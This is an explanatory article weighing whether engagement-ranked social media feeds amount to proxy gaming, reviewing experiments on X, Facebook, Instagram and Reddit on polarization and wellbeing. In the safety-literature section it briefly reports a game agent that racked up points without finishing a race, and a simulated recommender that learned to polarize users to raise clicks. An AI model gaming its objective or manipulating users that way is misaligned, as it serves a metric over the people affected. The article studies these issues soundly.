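# Engagement-ranked social media feeds as proxy gaming, and the evidence on polarization and wellbeing

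## Is ranking posts by engagement a case of proxy gaming?

An engagement-ranked feed orders social media posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning measurable user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Most major platforms, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (Twitter until 2023), build their main feed this way. The older alternative is the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

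AI safety researchers often cite engagement-ranked feeds as a real case of proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on a measurable stand-in for a goal but misses the goal itself. Here the stand-in is engagement, and the goal, on a charitable reading, is to show people posts they are glad to have seen. The alleged harms of missing that goal are political polarization and lower wellbeing.

### From predictions to a feed

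A platform cannot directly measure how much a post is worth to someone, so it trains machine-learning models on records of what people do. The models estimate the probability that a user will like, reply to, repost or otherwise interact with each post the platform might show them. The ranking software multiplies each probability by a weight that the platform's engineers have chosen, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described this as the standard design in *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He was writing about Twitter's decision to publish its weights, which no major platform had done before. Engineers keep the weights outside the main code because they adjust them so often.

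An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A friend's photo has a 10% chance of getting a like from the user and a 1% chance of getting a reply, so it scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20. An insulting political post has a 3% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.03 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.53. The insulting post ranks higher, even though the user values the photo more. This can happen even if the predictions are accurate, because an angry reply adds as much to the score as a friendly one.

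The ratio of ten to one is realistic. X released a new version of its ranking code in January 2026. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the code still weights and sums predicted actions, including negative ones such as muting, blocking and reporting. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about a later update of that code, gives a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. Replies get a higher weight partly because they are rare, so their predicted probabilities are tiny and would barely affect the score without a large multiplier.

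The same code contains corrections. When two users follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. Before these corrections, the invented probabilities above give the insulting post a score of 0.265 and the photo 0.10. If the friend is a mutual follow, the photo's score rises to 0.25. If the insulting post also comes from a stranger, its score drops to about 0.20 and the photo ranks higher. Settings that engineers revise from month to month can therefore reverse the order, so a finding about Twitter's feed in 2023 may not hold for X's feed today.

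### What the safety literature claims

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Proxy gaming means scoring well on a proxy in ways that don't achieve the goal it stands for. For example, in 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat racing game. The agent learned to pile up points by hitting the same three targets over and over without finishing the race.

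The argument that engagement ranking is proxy gaming rests on Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Replies may be a decent sign of interest among unselected posts. But when software searches thousands of posts for those most likely to draw replies, it will find many that draw them for other reasons, such as anger. Selecting posts this way weakens the correlation between replies and interest that made replies a sensible proxy.

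Two surveys of AI risk by Dan Hendrycks and various co-authors apply this kind of thinking to social media in different ways. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) mention engagement metrics twice, neither time as proxy gaming. In section 4.1, on objectives that are hard to specify, they write that clicks and watch time are easy to measure but often leave out, and work against, values such as wellbeing. In section 4.4, on unintended consequences, they write that some platforms maximized clickthrough rates as an approximation to enjoyment, which unintentionally addicted many users and lowered their wellbeing. Their paragraph on proxy gaming (4.3) instead uses the examples of the boat, students who take easy courses to protect their grades, and a bounty on dead cobras in Delhi that supposedly led people to breed cobras. They also distinguish cases where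 an optimizer subverts a proxy from cases like clickthrough, where the outcome is one that neither the optimizer nor whoever set the proxy intended.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, present the feeds of YouTube and Facebook as an existing case of proxy gaming. In their account, the proxy is time spent on the platform, and systems that maximize it often select "enraging, exaggerated, and addictive content". They add that people sometimes develop extreme or conspiratorial beliefs after the system repeatedly suggests certain content.

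These passages mix three claims: that engagement ranking selects posts people do not value, that it polarizes them, and that it makes them less happy. These claims need separate tests because any of them could be true without the others. For example, a feed might be full of posts its users would rather skip without changing their politics or mood.

Most experiments on polarization have measured affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other party, or issue polarization, the distance between partisans' views on policy. Neither is quite the same as holding extreme or conspiratorial beliefs. Researchers tested the polarization claim with Meta's cooperation in 2020, and tested the wellbeing claim by paying people to deactivate their accounts. The charge of proxy gaming depends most directly on the claim about what people value, because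 a feed that gave users what they valued would be meeting its goal, whatever its side effects.

Some safety researchers go further and worry that a recommender could learn to change its users so that their clicks are easier to get. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, showed this only in simulation. They used a program that learned by trial and error, with five simulated users and 30 recommendations per session. It learned to show partisan users articles from the opposing side because this made them click more on their own side's articles later. They had built that polarizing reaction into the simulated users, so the result shows what a learning system could exploit but is not evidence that any real feed does this.

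### Do people value what the ranking selects?

Researchers have long known that angry and emotional posts tend to attract engagement. This is weak evidence against the ranking, because users choose whom to follow and some choose angry accounts. Comparing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological feed for the same user accounts for those choices. But users might prefer the angrier posts from the accounts they follow, and pick them deliberately if they could. Ruling this out requires asking users about individual posts.

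Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their engagement-ranked feed and used an overlay to keep them from seeing the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Each participant then rated about twenty tweets from the two sets in random order. They judged what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and, if it was political, how it left them feeling about each political side. They also gave a stated preference, which is what users say they want to see rather than what they engage with. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

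They reported the differences in standard deviations (SD). An SD is the typical spread of an outcome across people, which lets readers compare effects measured on different scales. If an outcome follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.5 SD would move an average person to about the 69th percentile, and a shift of 0.1 SD to about the 54th.

| Outcome | Tweets | Engagement-ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
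|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | All | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author | Political | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | Political | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | Political | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | Political | +0.08 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | All | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | Political | −0.18 SD |

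The ranking favored angry and hostile tweets, well beyond what people's choice of accounts would produce. The pattern was the same when the researchers had GPT-4 label the tweets instead of relying on readers' judgments. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to come away happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms tune their rankings to bring people back. Readers did report more happiness from the engagement-ranked tweets (0.12 SD), but they also reported more anger (0.27 SD), sadness and anxiety.

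Only the last two rows of the table bear on proxy gaming, and they show opposite effects, neither of them large. Across the whole feed, users slightly preferred what the ranking chose, so the claim that engagement ranking selects posts people do not value is false for these users' feeds as a whole. The claim is true for political tweets, because users wanted the ones the ranking picked less than the ones they would have seen if the feed had shown the newest tweets.

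Even the positive result shows only a small benefit from the ranking. Internal experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed, so the ranking does improve the proxy. But when users are asked, it beats a chronological feed, which makes no attempt to judge what they might like, by only 0.06 SD.

There is some evidence that survey answers reflect what people value, although economists usually trust choices over stated preferences, and participants may tell a researcher that they want worthier reading than they really do. In the 2023 experiment behind *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people who saw recommendations matched to what they ideally wanted were less likely to take them up, and enjoyed them less, than people who saw recommendations matched to what they actually wanted. But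 they felt better off, thought their time better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and more inclined to use it again. Their greater inclination to return complicates a common defense of the platforms, that engagement cannot be a bad proxy because the real goal is to keep customers. The results also mean that "what people value" is not one quantity, since enjoyment was lower while these other measures were higher.

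Ranking by stated preferences has the drawback that it can favor the reader's own side. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by how much that person wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, apparently because people dislike political hostility mainly when it is aimed at them. Readers' feelings about the two sides were not significantly different from those under engagement ranking.

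The re-sorting covered about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to choose from. In a variant, Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of those without hostility. Adding this second goal, which users had not asked for, sharply reduced attacks on the other side without filling the feed with posts from the user's own side.

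Their study also measured reactions at a single moment. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, whereas a normal user would scroll past most of them. They felt worse about the other side just after reading a tweet, and that reaction may fade within the hour. On the other hand, if people have learned from years of engagement ranking to write angrier tweets, the chronological feed contains those tweets too, and the comparison understates the effect of ranking.

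### Values, replies and the party gap

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They recruited the users in September and October 2024 to match quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A language model trained on human judgments then labeled the values that posts in the users' feeds expressed. For posts from accounts that the users followed, the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in X's engagement-ranked "For You" feed.

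They then compared how the lists ordered the 19 values, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation. The average correlation between people's own values and the values in posts from the accounts they followed was 0.302, meaning that people follow accounts that broadly share their values. The average correlation between people's own values and the values that the ranking amplified was −0.150. X's ranking favored posts expressing rule-following, societal security and tradition, and held back posts expressing care for others and for nature.

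The figure was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a replication, it was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). The mismatch is therefore well supported for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans.

These correlations are weak. The ranking starts from posts that lean towards the user's values and pushes the selection somewhat away from them, so a negative correlation does not mean that the feed is full of values the user rejects. Caring about something is also different from wanting to read about it, so the direct question that Milli and colleagues asked is the better test of whether people value a post.

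Epstein and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They tracked what participants did in the 24 hours after installing the extension. In both parties, people tended to like and repost posts that fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.056 among Republicans and −0.070 among Democrats, so Democrats' replies went, if anything, to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but under the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. The suggested loop is that when a Democrat argues with a post, the models predict more replies from that person to similar posts, and the feed shows more of them. Engagement across the platform also matched Republicans' values better, which may weaken this effect for them.

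All of this evidence is correlational. Nobody assigned users to different feeds or changed the weight on replies, and Epstein and colleagues write that the mechanism still needs a causal test. The data on replies are also thin, with only about 65 replies (6.8%) among 961 labeled actions by 149 people. Stanford HAI's own news story about the research, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), goes further than the paper in reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with. In the paper, that is at most true of replies, and only for Democrats.

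The best support for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, whose post responding to the coverage is quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier confirmed that the algorithm had once favored replies, said that this was "no longer true", and named the reply predictor as the largest contributor to the ragebait people saw. He said that in July 2026 X gave replies to friends' posts a "15x boost" and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. The boost looks smaller in the published code, where X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, a fourfold increase. Bier gave no data for the fall in ragebait. If his claim is even roughly right, it is closer to a causal test than anything in the academic work, because the feed changed when X changed the weight it gave replies.

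Some of the same researchers have also tried ranking posts directly by values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in studies with 141 and 250 participants that feeds ranked by users' own values differ substantially from engagement-driven ones. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers". Milli and colleagues ran into much the same problem when they ranked tweets by what people said they wanted.

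## Did changing Facebook and Instagram feeds in 2020 reduce polarization?

Milli and colleagues measured how Twitter users felt about the other political side right after reading a tweet. To learn whether ranking changes attitudes for longer, researchers have to alter people's feeds for weeks or months, which is much easier with the platform's help. In the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, researchers worked with Meta to change the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users for three months around the presidential election. None of the three changes had a significant effect on polarization.

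### Who ran the study and who paid

Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started the project by approaching two academics, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor findings. The academic lead authors had the final say over research decisions and the text, and they registered their analysis plans before they had any data.

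Meta recruited participants through survey invitations at the top of their feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 14.6 million people saw the invitation on Facebook and 193,880 (1.3%) consented. The altered feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and participants could answer up to five surveys before and after the election. Participants were unusually heavy users. Those whose feeds stayed the same spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American who used it at least monthly. The researchers weighted the survey results to make them more representative of Facebook's users.

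### Three altered feeds

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some users a chronological feed. The journalist Mathew Ingram put the sample at more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues also removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users and, for about half of them, lowered the ranking of posts from friends, Pages and groups that Facebook's software classified as sharing the user's political leaning.

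Only the chronological feed removed engagement ranking. The other two treatments kept the ranking but changed which posts it could show or how high it could place them, so they provide weaker evidence on whether the ranking itself polarizes people.

| Change to the Facebook feed | Time on Facebook | Political content | Content from untrustworthy sources | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About −21% | +15% | +69% | No significant change |
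| No reshared posts | About −5% | About −20% | −31% | No significant change |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | No significant change | Slightly lower (−0.05 SD) | −28% (sources that repeatedly posted misinformation) | No significant change |

All changes are relative to people whose feeds stayed the same. The first figure for time spent compares the chronological group, which spent 37% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user, with the control group, which spent 73% more. Iyer misreads this comparison and gives the cut as 73%. Some of the time went to other apps. Iyer reports that people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

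Guess and colleagues had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce both affective and issue polarization, but it did not significantly change either. The chronological feed showed users more of some content that critics blame for polarization. Content from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% of the Facebook feed to about 4.4%, and political content rose too. But uncivil content, which made up about 3.2% of the feed, fell by 43%. This fits Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's ranking favored angry and hostile tweets. On Instagram, untrustworthy content rose by 22% and uncivil content did not fall.

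So any reduction in polarization from the chronological feed's lower hostility and less time on Facebook may have been offset by its extra politics and misinformation. The experiment without reshares partly tests this, because it lowered both political and untrustworthy content, and polarization still did not change significantly. Participants without reshares also knew less about the news. An experiment published in *Science Advances* in July 2026 tested the effect of misinformation more directly. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), the researchers cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months, and found no measurable effect on polarization. The extra misinformation in the chronological feed therefore probably didn't cancel out a large reduction in polarization.

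An effect can exist even when a result is non-significant, so it matters how large an effect the data can exclude. Nyhan and colleagues provide the most informative evidence here. They tested eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction on all eight. The estimate furthest from zero, 0.056 SD, was for how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology. The match was slightly closer among people who saw fewer like-minded posts, the opposite of what people worried about echo chambers would hope for. None of the 272 planned subgroup comparisons was significant either.

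These limits are tight, but the treatment was fairly mild. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of what participants saw to 36.2%. Posts from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and posts from sources that leaned neither way rose by more. When participants saw like-minded posts, they engaged with them at a higher rate than the control group did. The experiment therefore shows that cutting like-minded posts by about a third for three months does little to people's attitudes, but not what would happen if someone left an echo chamber entirely.

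The fourth paper from July 2023 was observational and covered 208 million American users. According to Iyer's summary, liberals and conservatives overlapped less in the political news they saw than in the political news they could have seen, and less still in the political news they engaged with.

### The emergency changes

The comparison between the two feeds has a further problem, because Meta changed the ordinary feed partway through the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes altered the control group's feed, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

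Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links. They sorted more than a thousand news outlets by their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores outlets for factual reporting, and tracked the share of views that went to untrustworthy ones. That share was about 24% lower between election day and early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the engagement-ranked feed than in the chronological one, and Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of that difference.

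By a rough calculation, if the emergency changes cut untrustworthy content in the engagement-ranked feed by 24% for the whole experiment, the gap between the feeds would have been about 22% without them, roughly half the measured gap. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the experiment began almost six weeks before election day. Bagchi and colleagues also compared the feed only before and after the changes, without a control group. They note that a surge of election misinformation might have masked part of the changes' effect. Still, the chronological feed would probably have shown more untrustworthy content than Facebook's usual one even without the emergency changes.

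Bagchi and colleagues did not measure polarization. They suggest that the emergency changes might explain other results in Guess and colleagues' paper, if exposure to misinformation is correlated with things like exposure to partisan news. Guess and colleagues may have compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild version of engagement ranking, and so understated the usual version's effect on polarization. This concern applies less to the experiment on like-minded sources, because both groups had engagement-ranked feeds and the emergency changes presumably affected both.

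*Science* published the critique in September 2024 with an editorial and a letter from the original authors, Courthouse News reported. The 2023 paper had already cautioned that results might differ under a different ranking system. But as Bagchi and colleagues reply, readers can't learn from that caveat that the ranking changed during the experiment. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, one of the critics, complained on University College Dublin's website that the paper makes Facebook's standard algorithm look good at stopping misinformation.

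Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who served as the project's independent observer, pointed out that the changes were not secret because Facebook had said publicly that it was changing its algorithm. But he also told the editor of *Science* that the researchers had not discussed the topic widely.

### What Meta controlled

Wagner watched more than 500 hours of the project's meetings and interviewed Meta's researchers and members of the academic team 41 times. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the collaboration should not be a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained why in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023).

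The academics never held the raw data on individual users. They checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. He saw one incident that fits this account. Meta had told the academics working on one paper that they could not have data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that it would have been possible to provide such data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

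The limit on which feeds the academics could test is more important for the polarization question. They could give people a chronological feed or have them deactivate their accounts, but Meta did not let them invent new ways of ranking posts, such as one designed to reduce hostility between the parties. Meta also influenced the order of the work by recommending that the team finish the feed experiments first. Its researchers had told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. There was also an innocent reason for this order, which was that experiments were quicker to analyze.

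Meta then claimed more than the results supported. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that the platforms' key features do not "alone" cause harmful affective polarization. Wagner said this went beyond the papers, and that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause. None of this suggests the estimates are wrong, but it is a reason to be careful about treating three interventions that Meta was willing to allow as a test of everything a feed can do.

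### What the null results leave open

The 2020 experiments are good evidence against the claim that Facebook's ranking makes users much more hostile to the other party and that a few months without it would undo the damage. Slower effects are harder to exclude. Three months is a short time to change party loyalties, and Wagner thought polarization was least likely to fall during an election. Participants also got political information from television, friends and other websites throughout the campaign, and only 6.9% of the posts the median American user saw on Facebook were political.

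The participants were also already using the platforms. If years of ranked feeds had shaped their views, a three-month break might not reverse that. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against this possibility, but they had no new users for comparison. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, so they cannot rule out that seeing more of it polarizes people.

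A more basic limit is that the researchers changed the feeds of individuals while almost everyone else kept the usual ranking. A longer experiment of the same kind would have the same problem. Participants with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds Facebook was ranking, which Iyer lists among the limitations that Guess and colleagues acknowledged. A friend who got angry at something in a ranked feed could pass it on to a participant who would otherwise have missed it.

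People writing posts could have noticed little of the experiment on like-minded sources, because its treatment group was about 11,700 of the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month, or roughly one user in 20,000. A politician with 100,000 American followers would have had about five of them in the group. If the politician had learned that insults spread further than policy proposals, the experiment gave no reason to stop posting insults, and participants with altered feeds could still see those posts.

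In a November 2026 commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson mainly argues that engagement ranking rewards some messages, teaches people who post which messages spread, and so gradually changes what is available for anyone to read. On this view, experiments could find little effect on individuals' beliefs even while ranking seriously damaged the supply of information. Clementson contrasts the 2020 results with a later experiment on X that did shift some political opinions, but thinks both leave out the effect on people who post. Milli and colleagues had raised the same objection to the chronological-feed experiment. In a blog post responding to the Meta papers, Kevin Munger went further and suggested that audience feedback to people who post is by far social media's largest effect.

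This is an argument rather than an experimental finding. People plausibly post more of what gets a response, but that doesn't show how much of the hostility on Facebook ranking causes. People rewarded each other for political insults long before feeds existed, and users of a chronological feed can also learn from likes and replies. To measure the effect, researchers would need to change the ranking for most of a poster's audience, perhaps by switching a whole region or a self-contained community to another feed, and then see whether people began to write differently. The 2020 experiments could not do this, so their null results are not evidence for or against Clementson's claim.

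## What have later experiments on X, Facebook and Reddit found?

The 2020 experiments turned engagement ranking off for people who were used to it, and Meta did not let the academics test their own rankings. Researchers have since addressed both limitations without a platform's cooperation. Paying X users to switch between its two feeds changed some of their political opinions but not their affective polarization. Browser extensions that reorder a feed by the content of its posts have changed affective polarization slightly.

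### Switching X's ranking on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American X users to the engagement-ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the ranked feed off, as in 2020, and of switching it on.

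Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked feed moved an index of opinions about policy and current events 0.12 SD to the right (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of people who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the ranking off changed the index by only 0.02 SD, which was not statistically significant. Neither switch had a significant effect on wellbeing or on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization.

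The evidence for a rightward shift comes from the roughly 1,200 participants who started on the chronological feed. Finding a significant effect in one group and none in another does not establish that the effects differ. Gauthier and colleagues put a formal test of the difference in their supplement, but the article does not give its result. A rough calculation from the published figures supports a difference. If switching the algorithm off simply reversed the effect of switching it on, the two effects would add up to zero. They add up to about 0.14 SD, nearly three times the standard error of that sum.

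The researchers attribute the difference to people following accounts they discover in the ranked feed and continuing to follow them afterwards. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The researchers also captured people's chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, and the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher among people who had been given the ranking. If something similar happens on Facebook, people who lost the ranking in 2020 would have kept seeing the sources it had led them to.

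The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Nobody in the experiment had the ranking switched on and then off, so the claim that its effects persist combines results from two groups who had chosen their original feeds. The difference between the groups' results remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but people who choose to avoid the ranking may also react to it differently. Since the ranked feed is X's default, most of these people had presumably used it before, so if early exposure has lasting effects, they should already have experienced some of them.

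The rightward shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions barely moved. If that pattern is real, the ranking increased polarization on issues without changing how people felt about the parties. The sample was too small to test for that pattern reliably.

It is also unclear whether the engagement objective caused the shift. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% of what people saw, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the algorithm promotes whatever political content is most engaging, which in this setting happened to be conservative, so the change in attitudes may be a by-product (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users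 towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). This view fits earlier research, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, which found that Twitter's ranking already favored right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. It also fits Epstein and colleagues' finding that engagement on X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

Engagement ranking is a plausible cause of the rightward shift, but this experiment does not isolate it, because moving from one feed to the other changes many things at once. The ranked feed adds posts from strangers, applies the engagement weights and includes any other adjustments X has made. Posts from news organizations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the ranked one, and the experiment cannot show whether that was because they attracted little engagement or because X had chosen to demote them. Gauthier and colleagues say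 that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's ranking and changed only where hostile political posts appeared, or how many there were. The experiment involved 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign, and *Science* published it in November 2025. Participants saw their usual feed for three days. For the next seven days, some saw the altered feed and a comparison group saw an unaltered one.

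The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes how a browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed and sent the posts to a server. A language model then checked every political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of the average feed before the changes began.

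In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team "didn't remove anything". In a parallel experiment, the extension inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that fit the reader's politics. This raised exposure by 23%.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week, ratings were 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group's among people shown fewer hostile posts, and 2.5 degrees colder among those shown more. Each result only just reached statistical significance (P values of 0.035 and 0.036), but Piccardi and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, and chance is less likely to produce both effects in the predicted directions than either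 one alone. In surveys placed inside the feed, the differences were slightly larger. Participants also reported feeling about 5 points less angry, on a 100-point scale, with fewer hostile posts and about 5 points angrier with more. The effects on emotions had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Nobody measured how long the change in feelings about the other party lasted.

Surprisingly, a 23% increase in hostile posts had as large an effect as a 91% reduction. The inserted posts may have had an unusually strong effect because they came from outside the person's own feed. The estimates are also imprecise, and each true effect could be well under one degree or more than four. Three quarters of participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

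This is good evidence that hostile political posts make people somewhat more hostile. Blaming engagement ranking for that also requires evidence that the ranking favors such posts. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostility towards the other side. But in Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, while hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This suggests that ranking could spread hostility partly by favoring politics in general. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, about a quarter of those screened, so the participants were people for whom the treatment could matter.

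### Five alternative rankings

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They chose three through a competition among researchers and selected the other two themselves. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people, some of whom kept the platforms' usual rankings as a control group. Most of the rankings were designed to favor "bridging" posts, which might improve relations between the parties.

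| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Time on X per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 SD | −0.025 SD | +0.15 min |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD* | −0.016 SD | +0.48 min* |
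| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | −0.020 SD | −0.064 SD* | +0.36 min* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 SD | −0.010 SD | −0.51 min* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics | −0.044 SD* | −0.068 SD* | +0.19 min |

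An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level. Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD on a measure that combines thermometer ratings of both parties with how comfortable people are having friends from each. Stray and colleagues also report that the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party fell by about 1.5 degrees, though this fall is not significant at the 5% level on its own. The average gap was about 40 degrees, and the rankings reduced it to about 39. Stray and colleagues describe this as undoing two and a half years of growing polarization, based on a rise of about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, which makes the change sound bigger than it is.

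The rankings had no significant effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other party's support for it. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD), based on whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen content they thought was bad for the world. Most of the decline came from the rankings that added news or stereotype-breaking posts. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that posts contradicting people's preconceptions can be unpleasant, and that people may have valued the posts that were replaced.

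### How strong is the evidence from the five rankings?

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 met the conditions for the final sample, which included keeping it for at least a week. About half of these completed either of the two later surveys. The early losses should not bias the comparison, since everyone had an unaltered feed for at least two weeks after signing up. Later dropout could have biased it, but response rates were similar in the treatment and control groups. It is less clear how the results apply to people who would never install such an extension or would soon remove it.

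The treatment was also weaker than "six months on three platforms" suggests. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most social media use happens on phones. Three of the five rankings had been running for only about a month by the pre-election survey. By the last survey, in January, participants had been seeing altered feeds for three to four months. These limits probably made the measured effects smaller than they would be if a platform adopted the rankings.

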